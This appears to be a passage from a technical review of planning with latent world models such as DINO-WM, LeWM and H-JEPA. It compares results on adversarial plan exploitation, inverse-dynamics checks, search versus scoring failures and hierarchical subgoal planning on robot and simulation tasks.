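Tian and colleagues take the problems that the plan from at least one round solves, and define the adversarial rate as the share of these that the final plan fails. They measured it for thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. The models included JEPA-WM, the improved model from Terver and colleagues.

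| Task | Planner and model | Adversarial rate | Problems lost, out of those solved in some round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
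| Push-T | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| Push-T | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| Push-T | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Seven combinations lose 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lose at most 8%. These percentages somewhat overstate exploitation, because a problem counts as solved even if only one lucky plan among 30 succeeds. With CEM on Wall, DINO-WM solved 82% of the problems in at least one round, although no single round solved more than 56%.

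Luck explains only part of the effect. Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidate plans from the same round and compared their predicted and real costs. At round 10 on Wall, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over to their real costs. By round 20 only 44% did, so the planner was choosing between plans mostly based on the model's errors.

Searching with three times as many samples did not solve the problem. Success rose on Wall from 39% to 45%, which is not a significant gain, and fell on Cube from 64% to 59%. Stopping early helped on Wall but could not raise success above the 56% peak.

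Searching for too long may also explain a failed replication. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) got 32% on Wall with DINO-WM and CEM without replanning, while the original paper reports 74%. They ran CEM for 30 rounds, but according to Tian and colleagues, the released Wall procedure stops after ten. The longer search can only be part of the explanation, since 74% is well above the 56% peak.

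### Why the predictions do not reveal a bad plan

An obvious remedy is to reject plans whose predicted future looks unusual. Tian and colleagues tested several measures of how unusual a predicted future is, using the problems that CEM had solved in an earlier round. They report each measure's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failing plan as more unusual than a random successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

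The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training example reached 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of the other scores for unusual predictions reached 0.56 and 0.63. These results make sense because the planner has optimised every plan to end near the goal image, which shows an ordinary scene, so a wrong prediction can look as normal as a right one.

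The actions were slightly more informative. On Wall, the share of actions outside the training range reached 63%. Clipping all actions to that range raised success there from 39% to 52%, but lowered it from 64% to 61% on Cube and from 77% to 70% on TwoRoom. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were out of range before clipping. Most of the adversarial plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

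### Reading the actions back from the prediction

Unlike an adversarial image, a plan includes the actions that should have produced the predicted states. An inverse-dynamics model estimates the action that leads from one state to the next, so it can detect when the planned actions don't match the predicted states, such as when the plan includes a large movement but the agent appears to have barely moved.

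In July 2026, Seo, Kim and Kwak's *ACID* introduced this check to planning with world models. ACID compares each planned action with the action inferred from the predicted states, and penalises the plan for any mismatch. Seo and colleagues tested it with four world models on six tasks, including some with rope-like and rigid objects, and report consistent improvements. With ACID, a planner could also match the original accuracy with much less computation.

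Tian and colleagues found a problem with this comparison when one predictor step covers several actions. For example, suppose an agent on a line makes five moves per step. The moves (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) both take it five units to the right, so its moves can't be determined from the states before and after the step. An inverse-dynamics model trained on squared error returns the average of the possible sequences, perhaps (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). If the plan was (5, 0, 0, 0, 0), comparing the two move by move gives a penalty of 4² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1² = 20, even though the predicted state is correct. Comparing the sums of the moves instead gives a penalty of zero.

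Their round-trip check therefore compares only the sum of the actions in each block. If g is the inverse-dynamics model and s(aₜ) the sum of the planned actions in block t, the mismatch is

r = average over blocks of ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²

and the planner minimises C + λr, where C is the usual planning cost. In every round, the method sets λ from the spread of C and r across the sampled plans, so that the penalty keeps the same influence as the costs shrink. A remaining constant sets how strong that influence is, and Tian and colleagues tuned it on about 50 separate problems per task.

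The inverse-dynamics model is a small network trained on pairs of real frames. Training took 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube. On TwoRoom, the model explained 96% of the variation in the summed actions, but a version that had to recover the separate actions did no better than guessing their average. The world model needs no retraining, and planning takes only 0.2% longer on Wall and 3.1% longer on Cube.

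The table gives success rates as percentages. "One plan" means the agent executed the final plan of a 30-round search without observing again.

| Planner | Wall, one plan | Cube, one plan | TwoRoom, one plan | Wall, replanning | Cube, replanning | TwoRoom, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 39 | 64 | 77 | 88 | 70 | 85 |
| CEM with per-action check | 64 | 71 | 78 | 76 | 75 | 83 |
| CEM with round-trip check | 76 | 79 | 81 | 89 | 81 | 87 |

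The per-action row uses ACID's target and published weights with the network from the round-trip study, so it isn't a full test of ACID. The two checks have the same target when each predictor step covers a single action.

The round-trip check's largest gain, on Wall, almost disappeared with replanning. The Wall procedure stops each search after ten rounds, before the plans get worse, and a second plan can correct the first. On Cube, the check still added 11 points. It also raised success for the other planners with a high adversarial rate. The largest of these increases was from 56% to 94%, for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall. As an alternative, Tian and colleagues penalised plans on which five predictors disagreed. This reached 61% on Wall, compared with 76% for the round-trip check, and required training four extra predictors.

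On tasks with a low adversarial rate, the check can reduce success, which fell from 67% to 52% for JEPA-WM on Push-T and from 100% to 92% for DINO-WM on PointMaze. The check also can't catch a plan whose predicted states are wrong but agree with its actions. For instance, the model might correctly predict how far the arm moves but wrongly predict that the cube moves with it.

### The faulty labels in the Wall data

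Part of the effect on Wall comes from a fault in the released recordings. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it predicts a change in position only half as large as the real one. CEM's adversarial plans contain oversized actions that look good only because of this error. The validation loss looked normal, so this ordinary check did not reveal the fault, just as an ordinary check missed the miscomputed loss in V-JEPA 2-AC.

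Tian and colleagues corrected the positions with the simulator and trained the model further. CEM's success rate without the round-trip check rose from 39% to 82%, and its adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. The extra training alone does not explain this, because the same training on the original labels gave a success rate of only 42% on a smaller set of 50 problems.

So the steep decline on Wall shows how a planner can exploit a systematic error, but it is a poor estimate of how often planners exploit a model trained on sound data. Four of the seven combinations with high adversarial rates are on Wall. Tian and colleagues retrained only DINO-WM, so it is unclear how much of JEPA-WM's rate has the same cause. LeWM gives better evidence of a general problem. It lost 47% of its solved problems on Reacher and 16% to 17% on Cube, and Tian and colleagues report no such fault on either.

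### Failures of search and failures of scoring

A planner can also fail because it never samples a good plan. To tell the two cases apart, Jia and colleagues took tasks with a known solution, such as the recorded actions that produced the goal image, and computed the planner's predicted cost for that solution. If this cost is lower than that of every plan the search tried, the planner would have chosen the solution if it had sampled it, so they call this a search failure. Otherwise, at least one plan from the search has a predicted cost as low as the real solution's or lower, which is a scoring failure.

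On Push-T, 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures were search failures, as were 23 of JEPA-WM's 28. This agrees with the low adversarial rates on that task. On short tasks in Metaworld, all 67 of DINO-WM's failures were scoring failures. The planning cost separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 on images the arm actually reached, but only 0.54 on the model's predictions of those images. The distance between features was therefore a good measure of success, but the predictions were too inaccurate for the planner to use it.

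Many of the Metaworld failures were due to the position of the robot's hand. CEM moved the object to its goal in 80 of 112 tasks, but the hand was also in the right place in only 45 of them. Jia and colleagues found only scoring failures in Robocasa too, using models trained on real robots. That test is weak, though, because standing still solved 69 of its 90 tasks.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. On Push-T, quadrupling the number of search samples raised DINO-WM's successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but DINO-WM's successes fell from 45 to 43. JEPA-WM's successes rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.

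Jia and colleagues also tried recorded demonstrations on 168 new Metaworld tasks. Using the world model to select from the 30 most relevant recorded action sequences solved 84 tasks with DINO-WM and 87 with JEPA-WM. Averaging the same 30 sequences, without a world model, solved 127. The averaging depends on knowing where the hand should end up, and without that information it solved only 13.

The two studies' accounts of Wall can both be true of the same problem, although they seem to disagree. Jia and colleagues classify 19 of DINO-WM's 25 failures there as search failures, because a scripted path through the door had a lower predicted cost than CEM's best final candidate. Suppose an early, rough solution has a predicted cost of 0.5, an adversarial plan 0.3 and the scripted path 0.1. CEM abandons the rough solution for the adversarial plan, as Tian and colleagues observed, and never finds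 the scripted path, even though its predicted cost is the lowest. The label "search failure" therefore doesn't mean that the model ranks all the other plans correctly.

### Prediction error and planning success

Maes and colleagues tested whether failed plans have larger prediction errors than successful ones, as one would expect if planners fail because predictions are wrong. They evaluated LeWM and PLDM on Push-T in four settings, with 256 trajectories in each: expert recordings from the training data, held-out expert recordings, random movements, and random movements in scenes with changed colours, shapes, sizes and backgrounds. The error rose as the settings became less familiar, but within every setting, the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

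This is less surprising given that the planner's choice depends on how errors differ between competing plans, which the average error along one trajectory doesn't measure. In the example with plans A to D, adding 3 to every error would make the model much less accurate on average, but the planner would still pick C. Changing only C's error from −3 to −2 would make it pick A. The parallel predictor from Feng and colleagues fits this explanation, since it halved the error on Push-T but hardly changed success.

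Maes and colleagues also conclude that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the prediction error, are the main cause of planning failures. Their data do not establish this. The overlap within each setting shows that familiarity doesn't determine the outcome either. Goals from random movements may also be harder to reach than goals from expert recordings, which would lower success for a reason unrelated to familiarity. Even if unfamiliar inputs do cause the failures, they may do so by producing prediction errors that favour bad plans.

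A better test keeps the inputs the same and changes only the predictor. Jia and colleagues did this on Push-T by storing the predictor's weights with fewer bits, which makes its predictions cruder. They started CEM from recorded action sequences, which reduces search failures. DINO-WM's successes fell from 86 out of 96 at full precision to 57 with six bits, 44 with five and 6 with four. JEPA-WM lost no successes with five bits but solved only one problem with three. So damaging the predictor alone can ruin planning in familiar scenes. But crude weights may cause different errors than an unfamiliar background does, so this test doesn't show how much each contributes to failures in ordinary use.

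### Training the model for the planner

A different approach trains the world model on the kinds of states and actions a planner will give it. In December 2025, Parthasarathy and colleagues published two such methods for planning by gradient descent. They started from DINO-WM and kept its DINOv2 encoder frozen.

Online world modelling starts with a plan from the gradient planner. The simulator executes the plan, and the encoder turns the resulting images into latent states. The predictor then trains on these states, which show the actual effects of the planned actions. The method needs a simulator, or a robot that can safely carry out bad plans.

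Adversarial world modelling needs only the existing recordings. For each recorded step, it looks for a small change δ_z to the latent state and a small change δₐ to the action that together make the prediction as wrong as possible. The predictor then trains to reduce

‖P(zₜ + δ_z, aₜ + δₐ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

The target remains the recorded next state, which is not exactly right because the changed action should have a slightly different effect. But using this target trains the predictor to be less sensitive to tiny changes, which makes the planning cost smoother and easier for gradient descent to follow. The changes have to stay small, since large changes to the visual features could greatly reduce success in tests on Wall. Finding the worst change exactly would be slow, so the method takes a single gradient step towards it. Using two or three steps brought no consistent benefit.

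The table gives success rates in per cent with replanning, for CEM and for the gradient method Adam.

| Model | Search | Push-T | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | CEM | 92 | 90 | 82 |
| DINO-WM | Adam | 76 | 68 | 80 |
| DINO-WM with online training | Adam | 76 | 88 | 80 |
| DINO-WM with adversarial training | Adam | 92 | 94 | 94 |
| DINO-WM with adversarial training | CEM | 92 | 98 | 94 |

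Planning with Adam on the adversarially trained model matched or beat CEM on the original model in about a tenth of the time. The speed gain is clearer than any gain in score, because with 50 trials per entry, even the 12-point lead on Wall is slightly less than two standard errors. Among the harder tasks, Adam on the adversarially trained model scored 76% on Reacher, compared with 66% for CEM on the original model. The two scored about the same on Rope and Granular.

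The advantage also depends on replanning. When the agent executed one plan in full, Adam with adversarial training reached 70% on PointMaze, still 20 percentage points below CEM on the original model.

Parthasarathy and colleagues found that DINO-WM's predictions on Push-T were less accurate for planned actions than for expert ones. Online and adversarial training both removed this gap, but online training left the success rate with Adam unchanged at 76%. More accurate predictions along the planner's own paths were therefore not enough to improve its success rate, so prediction error may not fully explain why gradient planners fail. Adversarial training may have worked because it made the cost smoother. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the online method used 6,000 trajectories and the adversarial method used 20,000.

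Other researchers add training signals that tie the latent states more closely to actions. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) trains a model to infer the recorded action from two successive states, and also from the current state and the goal. Both signals use only the features of real images, so they can improve an encoder that is still training but would have no effect on a model with a frozen one. *FICReg* (ICML 2026) instead trains an inverse-dynamics model on real transitions, freezes it and uses it to evaluate the predictor's output during training. This is close to a round-trip check, and it could in principle work with a frozen encoder because it acts on the predictions.

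*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) targets the ranking of plans more directly. It trains the model on comparisons between the action an agent took and alternative actions. This substantially reduced the gap between planned and real outcomes and improved planning with LeWM and with another model that already used inverse dynamics.

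### Scoring a step that the agent never executes

Planning can fail even with a perfect model if the planner scores a state that the agent won't reach before it plans again. Planners often compute the cost at the end of the horizon, H steps ahead, but execute only the first K steps before replanning. Suppose an agent on a line starts at 0 and has to reach 3, with H = 4 and K = 2. One plan visits 1, 2, 3 and 3. Another visits −1, −1, 1 and 3. Both end at the goal, so both have a cost of zero. But after two steps the agent is at 2 under the first plan and at −1 under the second. If the planner keeps choosing plans like the second, the agent may never reach 3, because the moves towards it always come after the steps that are executed.

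Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (ICML 2026), found that this mismatch can make a usable model look bad. In their tests of LeWM-style models, computing the cost at step K, where the agent stops and observes, repaired planning on Push-T and TwoRoom. A running cost, which adds up the distance to the goal at every step, substantially improved results across a wider set of standard tasks. In the example, the squared distances add up to 5 for the direct plan and 36 for the other. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) also averages the cost over the whole rollout and reports that scoring only the last state is far worse.

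Success rates therefore depend on H, K and the scoring rule as well as on the model. For instance, Parthasarathy and colleagues' gradient planner looked five steps ahead, executed one and used a running cost that gave more weight to earlier steps on Push-T and to later steps on PointMaze and Wall.

That choice makes sense because a running cost penalises detours. If the only door is behind the agent, every step towards it may increase the distance to the goal. In TwoRoom Far Door, a test of this situation built by Vesessook and Yang, the best planner using a single latent cost succeeded in only 26.5% of trials. Giving the agent intermediate waypoints and a separate controller for the short moves between them raised success to 78.8–92.7%. Retrieving the nearest recorded example also performed well, so the recordings may account for much of that gain.

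## Planning over longer horizons with several timescales and subgoals

On Push-T, DINO-WM's success rate falls from 84% when the goal is 25 environment steps away to 55% at 50 steps and 17% at 75. These figures come from *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (April 2026), which introduced HWM, a planner that works on two timescales rather than the single timescale of a "flat" planner.

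### Three reasons why long plans fail

One reason is accumulated prediction error, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of predictions.

The number of possible action sequences also grows exponentially with the planning horizon. With ten possible actions per step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and 10¹⁵ sequences of 15. Robot actions are continuous, but the chance of sampling a good plan still shrinks exponentially. If 30% of random actions are good enough at each step, and a plan works only if all its actions are, then about one random plan in 400 works over five steps, one in 170,000 over ten, and one in 70 million over 15. CEM improves on these odds only if some early samples are partly right and score better as a result.

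Finally, the distance to the goal can be a misleading measure of progress. To move a cup across a table, a gripper must first go to the cup, even if the goal image shows both on the far side. Going to the cup makes the scene look less like the goal. This problem can cause even a short plan to fail, and a perfect model doesn't remove it.

The remedies below help with different causes.

| Remedy | Accumulated error | Growth of the search | Misleading distance |
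|---|---|---|---|
| A slow model that predicts further per step | Fewer predictions | Fewer choices | The horizon can cover a whole detour |
| Macro-actions, which compress many actions into a few numbers | No effect | Fewer numbers per choice | No effect |
| Subgoals | Shorter rollouts | Shorter searches | Helps if the subgoals lie on a workable route |
| Measuring distance in a more abstract latent space | No effect | No direct effect | Ignores details that don't matter |
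| Starting from recorded or learned plans | No effect | Better candidates | Can suggest a detour |

### Planning with perfect predictions

In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (June 2026) tested how much a better model could help. They replaced the predictor in LeWM, whose encoder learns from the task's recordings, with the simulator itself. They kept the encoder, the planning cost and the number of CEM samples the same.

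With perfect predictions, success fell from 87.7% to 85.5% on TwoRoom and rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on OGBench Cube. In 86 of the 87 failed TwoRoom trials and 127 of the 139 failed Cube trials, neither of the two logged searches contained a candidate that reached the goal. When a search did contain one, the planning cost nearly always ranked a successful candidate first.

Gao and colleagues conclude that limited search is the bottleneck on these tasks. Prediction error clearly isn't, but the planning cost may also contribute, because CEM uses it to decide where to sample next. In TwoRoom, for example, a local minimum at the wall would draw later samples away from the door. Consistent with this, CEM still performed worse than their own method when given twice as many rounds.

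That method, IMWM, starts CEM from the recorded demonstration whose start and goal most resemble the current ones. It also adds a second term to the cost, a learned score of how well an action sequence suits the start and goal. Success reached 99.2% on TwoRoom and 94.7% on Cube, but rose by only 2.8 points on Push-T. Most of the gain came from the better starting point, which on its own raised success on Cube from 66.2% to 88.3%. On Reacher, starting from a demonstration lowered success from 83.2% to 64.8%, so IMWM includes a check that turns this step off there.

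Much of IMWM's gain comes from the demonstrations rather than from better use of the world model. When the world model's predictions were removed from the planning objective, the retrieved demonstrations and the learned score still reached 83.8% on Cube, compared with 66.2% for the world model alone. IMWM therefore needs recordings of successful attempts at similar tasks.

### How HWM plans on two timescales

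HWM has a fast and a slow predictor, which share one encoder. The fast one is an ordinary world model such as DINO-WM. To train the slow one, the researchers pick waypoints from each recording, for example five frames from a stretch of 25 to 70 steps on Push-T. A small transformer, the action encoder, compresses all the actions between two waypoints into a short vector called a macro-action. The slow predictor F then learns to predict the next waypoint's latent state from the current state z and the macro-action m:

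ẑ_next = F(z, m)

The action encoder and the slow predictor are trained together to reduce the error of this prediction. The training favours macro-actions that retain information that helps predict where the actions lead, so nobody has to define skills such as "grasp" or "lift".

Planning then works from the top down:

1. Encode the current image and the goal image.
2. Use CEM to find the macro-actions whose last predicted state is closest to the goal.
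3. Take the first predicted waypoint of that plan as the subgoal.
4. Use CEM with the fast predictor to find ordinary actions that end close to the subgoal.
5. Execute the first part of these actions, observe the result and plan again.

Each subgoal in HWM is a latent state, so the method does not need to generate images. The fast planner can use the subgoal directly as its target because both predictors use the same latent space.

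For Push-T goals 75 steps away, a flat plan has 15 predictor steps of ten numbers each, so CEM must choose 150 numbers at once. HWM's fast search covers only five predictor steps, or 50 numbers. On the real robot, the slow search chooses two macro-actions of four numbers each.

In maze navigation, replacing the compressed macro-actions with the full list of actions cut success on the longest routes from 83% to 37%. On the robot, macro-actions of four numbers worked best. Very small ones could not represent valid plans, while large ones allowed subgoals that the fast planner could not reach.

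The slow predictor also reduces accumulated error. Predicting two seconds ahead on robot recordings takes up to 16 fast predictions or one slow one. The fast predictor was more accurate up to one second ahead and the slow one beyond about 1.5 seconds.

### What HWM gains on a robot and in simulation

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* uses three kinds of world model to compare flat and two-level planning. The maze model's encoder was trained on maze recordings, while the other two models use frozen pretrained encoders.

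| Task | Encoder | Flat planning (% success) | HWM (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Franka arm, pick and place a cup | Frozen V-JEPA 2 | 0 | 70 |
| Real Franka arm, pick and place a box | Frozen V-JEPA 2 | 0 | 60 |
| Real Franka arm, open or close a drawer | Frozen V-JEPA 2 | 30 | 70 |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | Frozen DINOv2 | 84 | 89 |
| Push-T, goal 50 steps away | Frozen DINOv2 | 55 | 78 |
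| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | Frozen DINOv2 | 17 | 61 |
| Maze, route of 5–8 cells | Learned (PLDM) | 100 | 100 |
| Maze, route of 9–12 cells | Learned (PLDM) | 84 | 95 |
| Maze, route of 13–16 cells | Learned (PLDM) | 44 | 83 |

On the robot, both planners received only the final goal image, without the intermediate pictures that Assran and colleagues had supplied by hand. Adding one picture of the grasp raised the flat planner's success from 0% to 80% with both objects. Its predictor was therefore good enough for the task, but the planner needed an intermediate target. HWM also reached 80% with these pictures, so its own subgoals were somewhat worse than a person's.

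The pick-and-place figures come from 50 trials per object, made up of ten start-and-goal pairs with five attempts each. Repeated attempts nearly always had the same outcome, so the results are closer to ten independent trials than to 50. The difference between the planners is still clear, since HWM reliably moved the cup in seven of the ten pairs and the flat planner reliably moved it in none.

π0.5-DROID, a policy from Physical Intelligence, did almost as well as HWM on the cup (68%) but worse on the box (36%). It received written instructions instead of a goal image and also had a camera on the wrist, so this comparison is loose.

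On Push-T, HWM reached higher success rates with as little as a third of the planning computation. Its greater size doesn't explain the improvement, since a flat model with slightly more parameters scored 35% at 50 steps and 15% at 75. The gain on the longest maze routes is less certain. In the paper's comparison of model sizes, a flat model the same size as the one in the table scored 63% rather than the table's 44%, which would reduce HWM's lead from 39 points to 20.

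### Where hierarchy fails in LeWM

*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, July 2026) added the same kind of slow predictor to LeWM, keeping LeWM's learned encoder and fast predictor unchanged. The extra level made planning worse. With Push-T goals 25 steps away, success fell from 94.0% to 89.3%, and it fell further at 50 steps.

| Planner | Goal 50 steps away (% success) | Goal 75 steps away (% success) |
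|---|---|---|
| Flat LeWM | 52.7 | 18.0 |
| Two levels, unrestricted search | 38.7 | 15.3 |
| Two levels, search near recorded macro-actions | 48.7 | 32.7 |
| The same, with all subgoals fixed at the start | 64.0 | 22.0 |

Replacing the planned subgoals with the true future states from the recording raised success at 50 steps to 73.3%. The fast planner could therefore follow good subgoals, but the slow planner was failing to supply them.

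They then compared the slow model's predictions for recorded macro-actions with its predictions for those that CEM chose, using two-stage plans. CEM's macro-actions brought the predicted final state almost exactly to the goal, with an error of 0.011 compared with 0.216 for the recorded ones. But they put the first predicted waypoint much further from the recorded waypoint (0.347 compared with 0.081). A different route could also produce a distant first waypoint, but decoded pictures of CEM's subgoals were blurred and did not show a clear position for the block.

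Adversarial plans also arise at the higher level, because the slow predictor has only trained on macro-actions that encode real movements, while CEM can choose any vector of the right length. Caselli and colleagues therefore made CEM sample close to macro-actions from the training recordings. This more than doubled success at 75 steps, but at 50 steps the planner still did worse than flat LeWM until they also fixed the whole sequence of subgoals at the start. Fixing the sequence prevents later searches from disrupting a good plan, but also from correcting a bad one, which may be why it lowered success at 75 steps.

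HWM limits each number in a macro-action to the range seen in training, excluding the most extreme values, which may partly explain its better results. It also uses a much larger model on Push-T. Caselli and colleagues therefore present their findings as conditions for adding hierarchy to a small model, not as evidence against hierarchy in general.

### H-JEPA: a separate latent space for each level

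HWM measures distances at both levels in the same features, which is a disadvantage when the goal image shows more than the task requires. In Visual AntMaze, for example, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk to the place shown in the goal image. The image also shows a leg pose, which doesn't matter for the task but changes the features.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026) gives each level of its world model a separate latent space. The bottom level is LeWM, which learns its encoder from scratch. A second encoder turns the latent states of level 1 into those of level 2, and each higher level is built the same way. Each level predicts twice as far ahead per step as the one below. All levels train together, each with a prediction error and the SIGReg penalty against collapse.

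Because each encoder is trained on prediction error, it tends to drop information that its level cannot predict over its time horizon. An ant's legs swing back and forth many times while its body crosses a room. Probes recovered the leg pose less and less accurately at higher levels but could still recover the ant's position.

During planning, the first state that level 2 predicts becomes the subgoal for level 1. If E₂ is the encoder from level 1 to level 2, the lower planner minimises

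‖E₂(ẑ₁) − subgoal‖²

where ẑ₁ is its own predicted state. Any leg pose is acceptable as long as the ant ends up in the right place.

On AntMaze, flat LeWM succeeded in 18% of trials, while H-JEPA succeeded in 39% with two levels, 73% with three and 63% with four. To find out which part of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues built a version of HWM with the same training and data, in which all levels share one latent space. The three-level H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as this version.

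They also tested flat planning with one change, measuring the distance to the goal in a higher latent space. This reached 31% with the two-level model, close to the full planner's 39%, but only 22% with the three-level model, compared with 73% for the full planner. The three-level model therefore needs both the abstract distances and the division into shorter searches.

Separate latent spaces made little difference on Push-T or in a four-room navigation task, where H-JEPA and the HWM version performed similarly. The encoders discarded little information in the manipulation tasks, where the fast and slow parts of the scene change at more similar speeds. The three-level model also performed poorly on Push-T. The researchers suspect a lack of data, because three levels require long training clips and many Push-T recordings are too short. In each pass through the data, the three-level model was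 trained on only 58% as many transitions as LeWM.

Training an encoder to drop unpredictable details can also make it drop the robot, which cannot happen when the encoder is frozen. In DROID's varied rooms, the encoder kept the easily predicted background and dropped the arm, which is harder to predict. Plans were useless until the researchers added an inverse-dynamics loss. With this loss, planning at two levels produced paths closer to the recorded ones than planning at one level did, and H-JEPA did better than the HWM version, though no robot carried out these plans.

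### WARP-JEPA: trained networks that propose plans

H-JEPA searches by gradient descent at every level, which can take more than 90 seconds per episode. Li, Zhou and colleagues replaced most of this search with trained networks in *WARP-JEPA* (November 2026). They trained 30 H-JEPA models, froze them along with their learned encoders, and then trained one proposal network for each level.

The top-level network proposes 32 plans, and each lower-level network proposes 16. The frozen world model predicts the result of each plan, and the planner chooses the one with the lowest cost. During training, each network's loss combines the predicted cost, mostly that of its best proposal, with the distance between the recorded actions and the nearest proposal. Because the distance term applies only to the nearest proposal, the others can represent different routes, such as passing an obstacle on the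 other side.

The table compares the two planners on two-level models. The largest gain in success was 33.3 percentage points, on AntMaze.

| Task | Success, gradient search (%) | Success, WARP-JEPA (%) | Seconds per episode, gradient search | Seconds per episode, WARP-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 40.8 | 64.7 | 25.3 | 1.3 |
| Four rooms | 83.3 | 100 | 45.1 | 2.9 |
| AntMaze | 45.3 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 5.7 |
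| OGBench Cube | 48.0 | 74.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

Across all depths, WARP-JEPA was 9.6 to 18.8 times faster on the long tasks and about three times faster on Cube. With three levels on AntMaze, it raised success from 58.7% to 80.7%. Zhang and colleagues report 73% for gradient search at that depth, so the gain over H-JEPA's original result is smaller.

An experiment on Push-T shows why a faster, less thorough search can do better. Gradient search found plans with a typical predicted cost of 16.9, compared with 73.7 for one version of WARP-JEPA, yet it succeeded slightly less often (42% against 48%, a difference that could be chance). The recorded expert actions had a predicted cost of 215, even though they had led to the goal and an accurate model would have given them a cost near zero. Below a certain point, a lower cost therefore reflects the model's errors more than the quality of the plan.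 Refining WARP-JEPA's proposals with a few gradient steps lowered their cost to 23.2 but did not reliably improve success.

The world model still helps to choose among the proposals. With one proposal instead of 32, success on Push-T fell from 48% to 19%. But better proposals cannot make up for a poor model. With four levels on Push-T, where each top-level step covers 40 environment steps, no planner succeeded in more than 1.2% of trials.

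### FF-JEPA: subgoals without a goal image

A user may not have a picture of the finished task. *FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, first published June 2026) instead predicts subgoals with a network trained on demonstration videos, which are labelled with the task but not with the robot's actions. Given a task and the current image, the network predicts the next few latent states. CEM then uses a frozen world model, trained on separate recordings that include actions, to search for actions that reach the first of these states, and the process repeats.

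The planner does not search over macro-actions, so it cannot exploit errors in a slow model. The subgoals also tend to follow routes that worked in the demonstrations, including any detours. Masip and colleagues tested the method on Push-T, on LIBERO-Goal (ten kitchen tasks for a simulated arm) and on Basement, where a simulated four-legged robot walks to a named object in a building. Diffusion Policy, shown in the last row below, imitates the same demonstrations but also has access to their actions.

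| Method | Push-T (share of target covered) | LIBERO-Goal (% success) | Basement (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat planning to a goal image | 0.15 | 4 | 5 |
| HWM | 0.41 | 5 | 29 |
| FF-JEPA, one predicted future | 0.82 | 89 | 82 |
| FF-JEPA, sampled futures | 0.76 | 83 | 91 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.86 | 95 | 65 |

FF-JEPA's lead over the goal-image planners reflects both its design and its access to demonstrations of the tasks, which the planners lacked. On LIBERO-Goal, the planners also started from different positions. The comparison with Diffusion Policy is more informative, and suggests that a world model can make up for most of what is lost without action labels.

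Sampling several futures helped in Basement because a robot stuck against a wall eventually received a different subgoal, whereas the version that predicted only one future kept repeating the same subgoal. Both versions only have to handle tasks from a fixed list of instructions.

The main results use encoders trained on recordings from each environment. With a frozen DINO encoder instead, the version that predicts one future covered 0.53 of the target on Push-T and succeeded in 82% of LIBERO-Goal trials and 59% of Basement trials. The method works with pretrained features, but less well than with the trained encoders in all three environments.

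### Subgoals that the lower planner can reach

A subgoal can be a possible scene that the fast planner still cannot reach. If a cup blocks a drawer, an open drawer is a sensible subgoal, but a planner that only pulls the handle will fail. In *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (November 2026), He, Hu and colleagues argued that the upper level should predict where the fast planner will end up when it pursues a subgoal. In the drawer example, the upper level would predict a closed drawer and look for another subgoal, such as moving the cup.

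RS-JEPA learns these outcomes through practice. Before any practice, it assumes that the lower planner reaches every subgoal, which makes intermediate subgoals pointless, so it performs like a flat planner. After each round of practice, it trains on the states that the lower planner actually reached.

He and colleagues also tested HWM and H-JEPA with the same frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder on LIBERO-Long, a set of multi-stage tasks for a simulated arm. This test is the most direct evidence on whether H-JEPA's gains carry over to pretrained features.

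| Planner | Success (%) | Predictions per decision (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat V-JEPA 2-AC | 11.6 | 25.6 |
| HWM | 20.3 | 9.8 |
| H-JEPA | 24.0 | 12.1 |
| RS-JEPA with an ordinary world model as its upper level | 27.4 | 1.6 |
| RS-JEPA | 50.7 | 1.4 |
| States from demonstrations as subgoals | 61.2 | 1.2 |

Both earlier hierarchies still beat flat planning on frozen features, but H-JEPA's lead over HWM is small compared with its lead on AntMaze. On LIBERO-Object, where the tasks are shorter, H-JEPA scored slightly below flat planning. RS-JEPA's success rate fell by almost half when an ordinary world model replaced its upper level, which supports the argument that reachability is a main weakness of these hierarchies.

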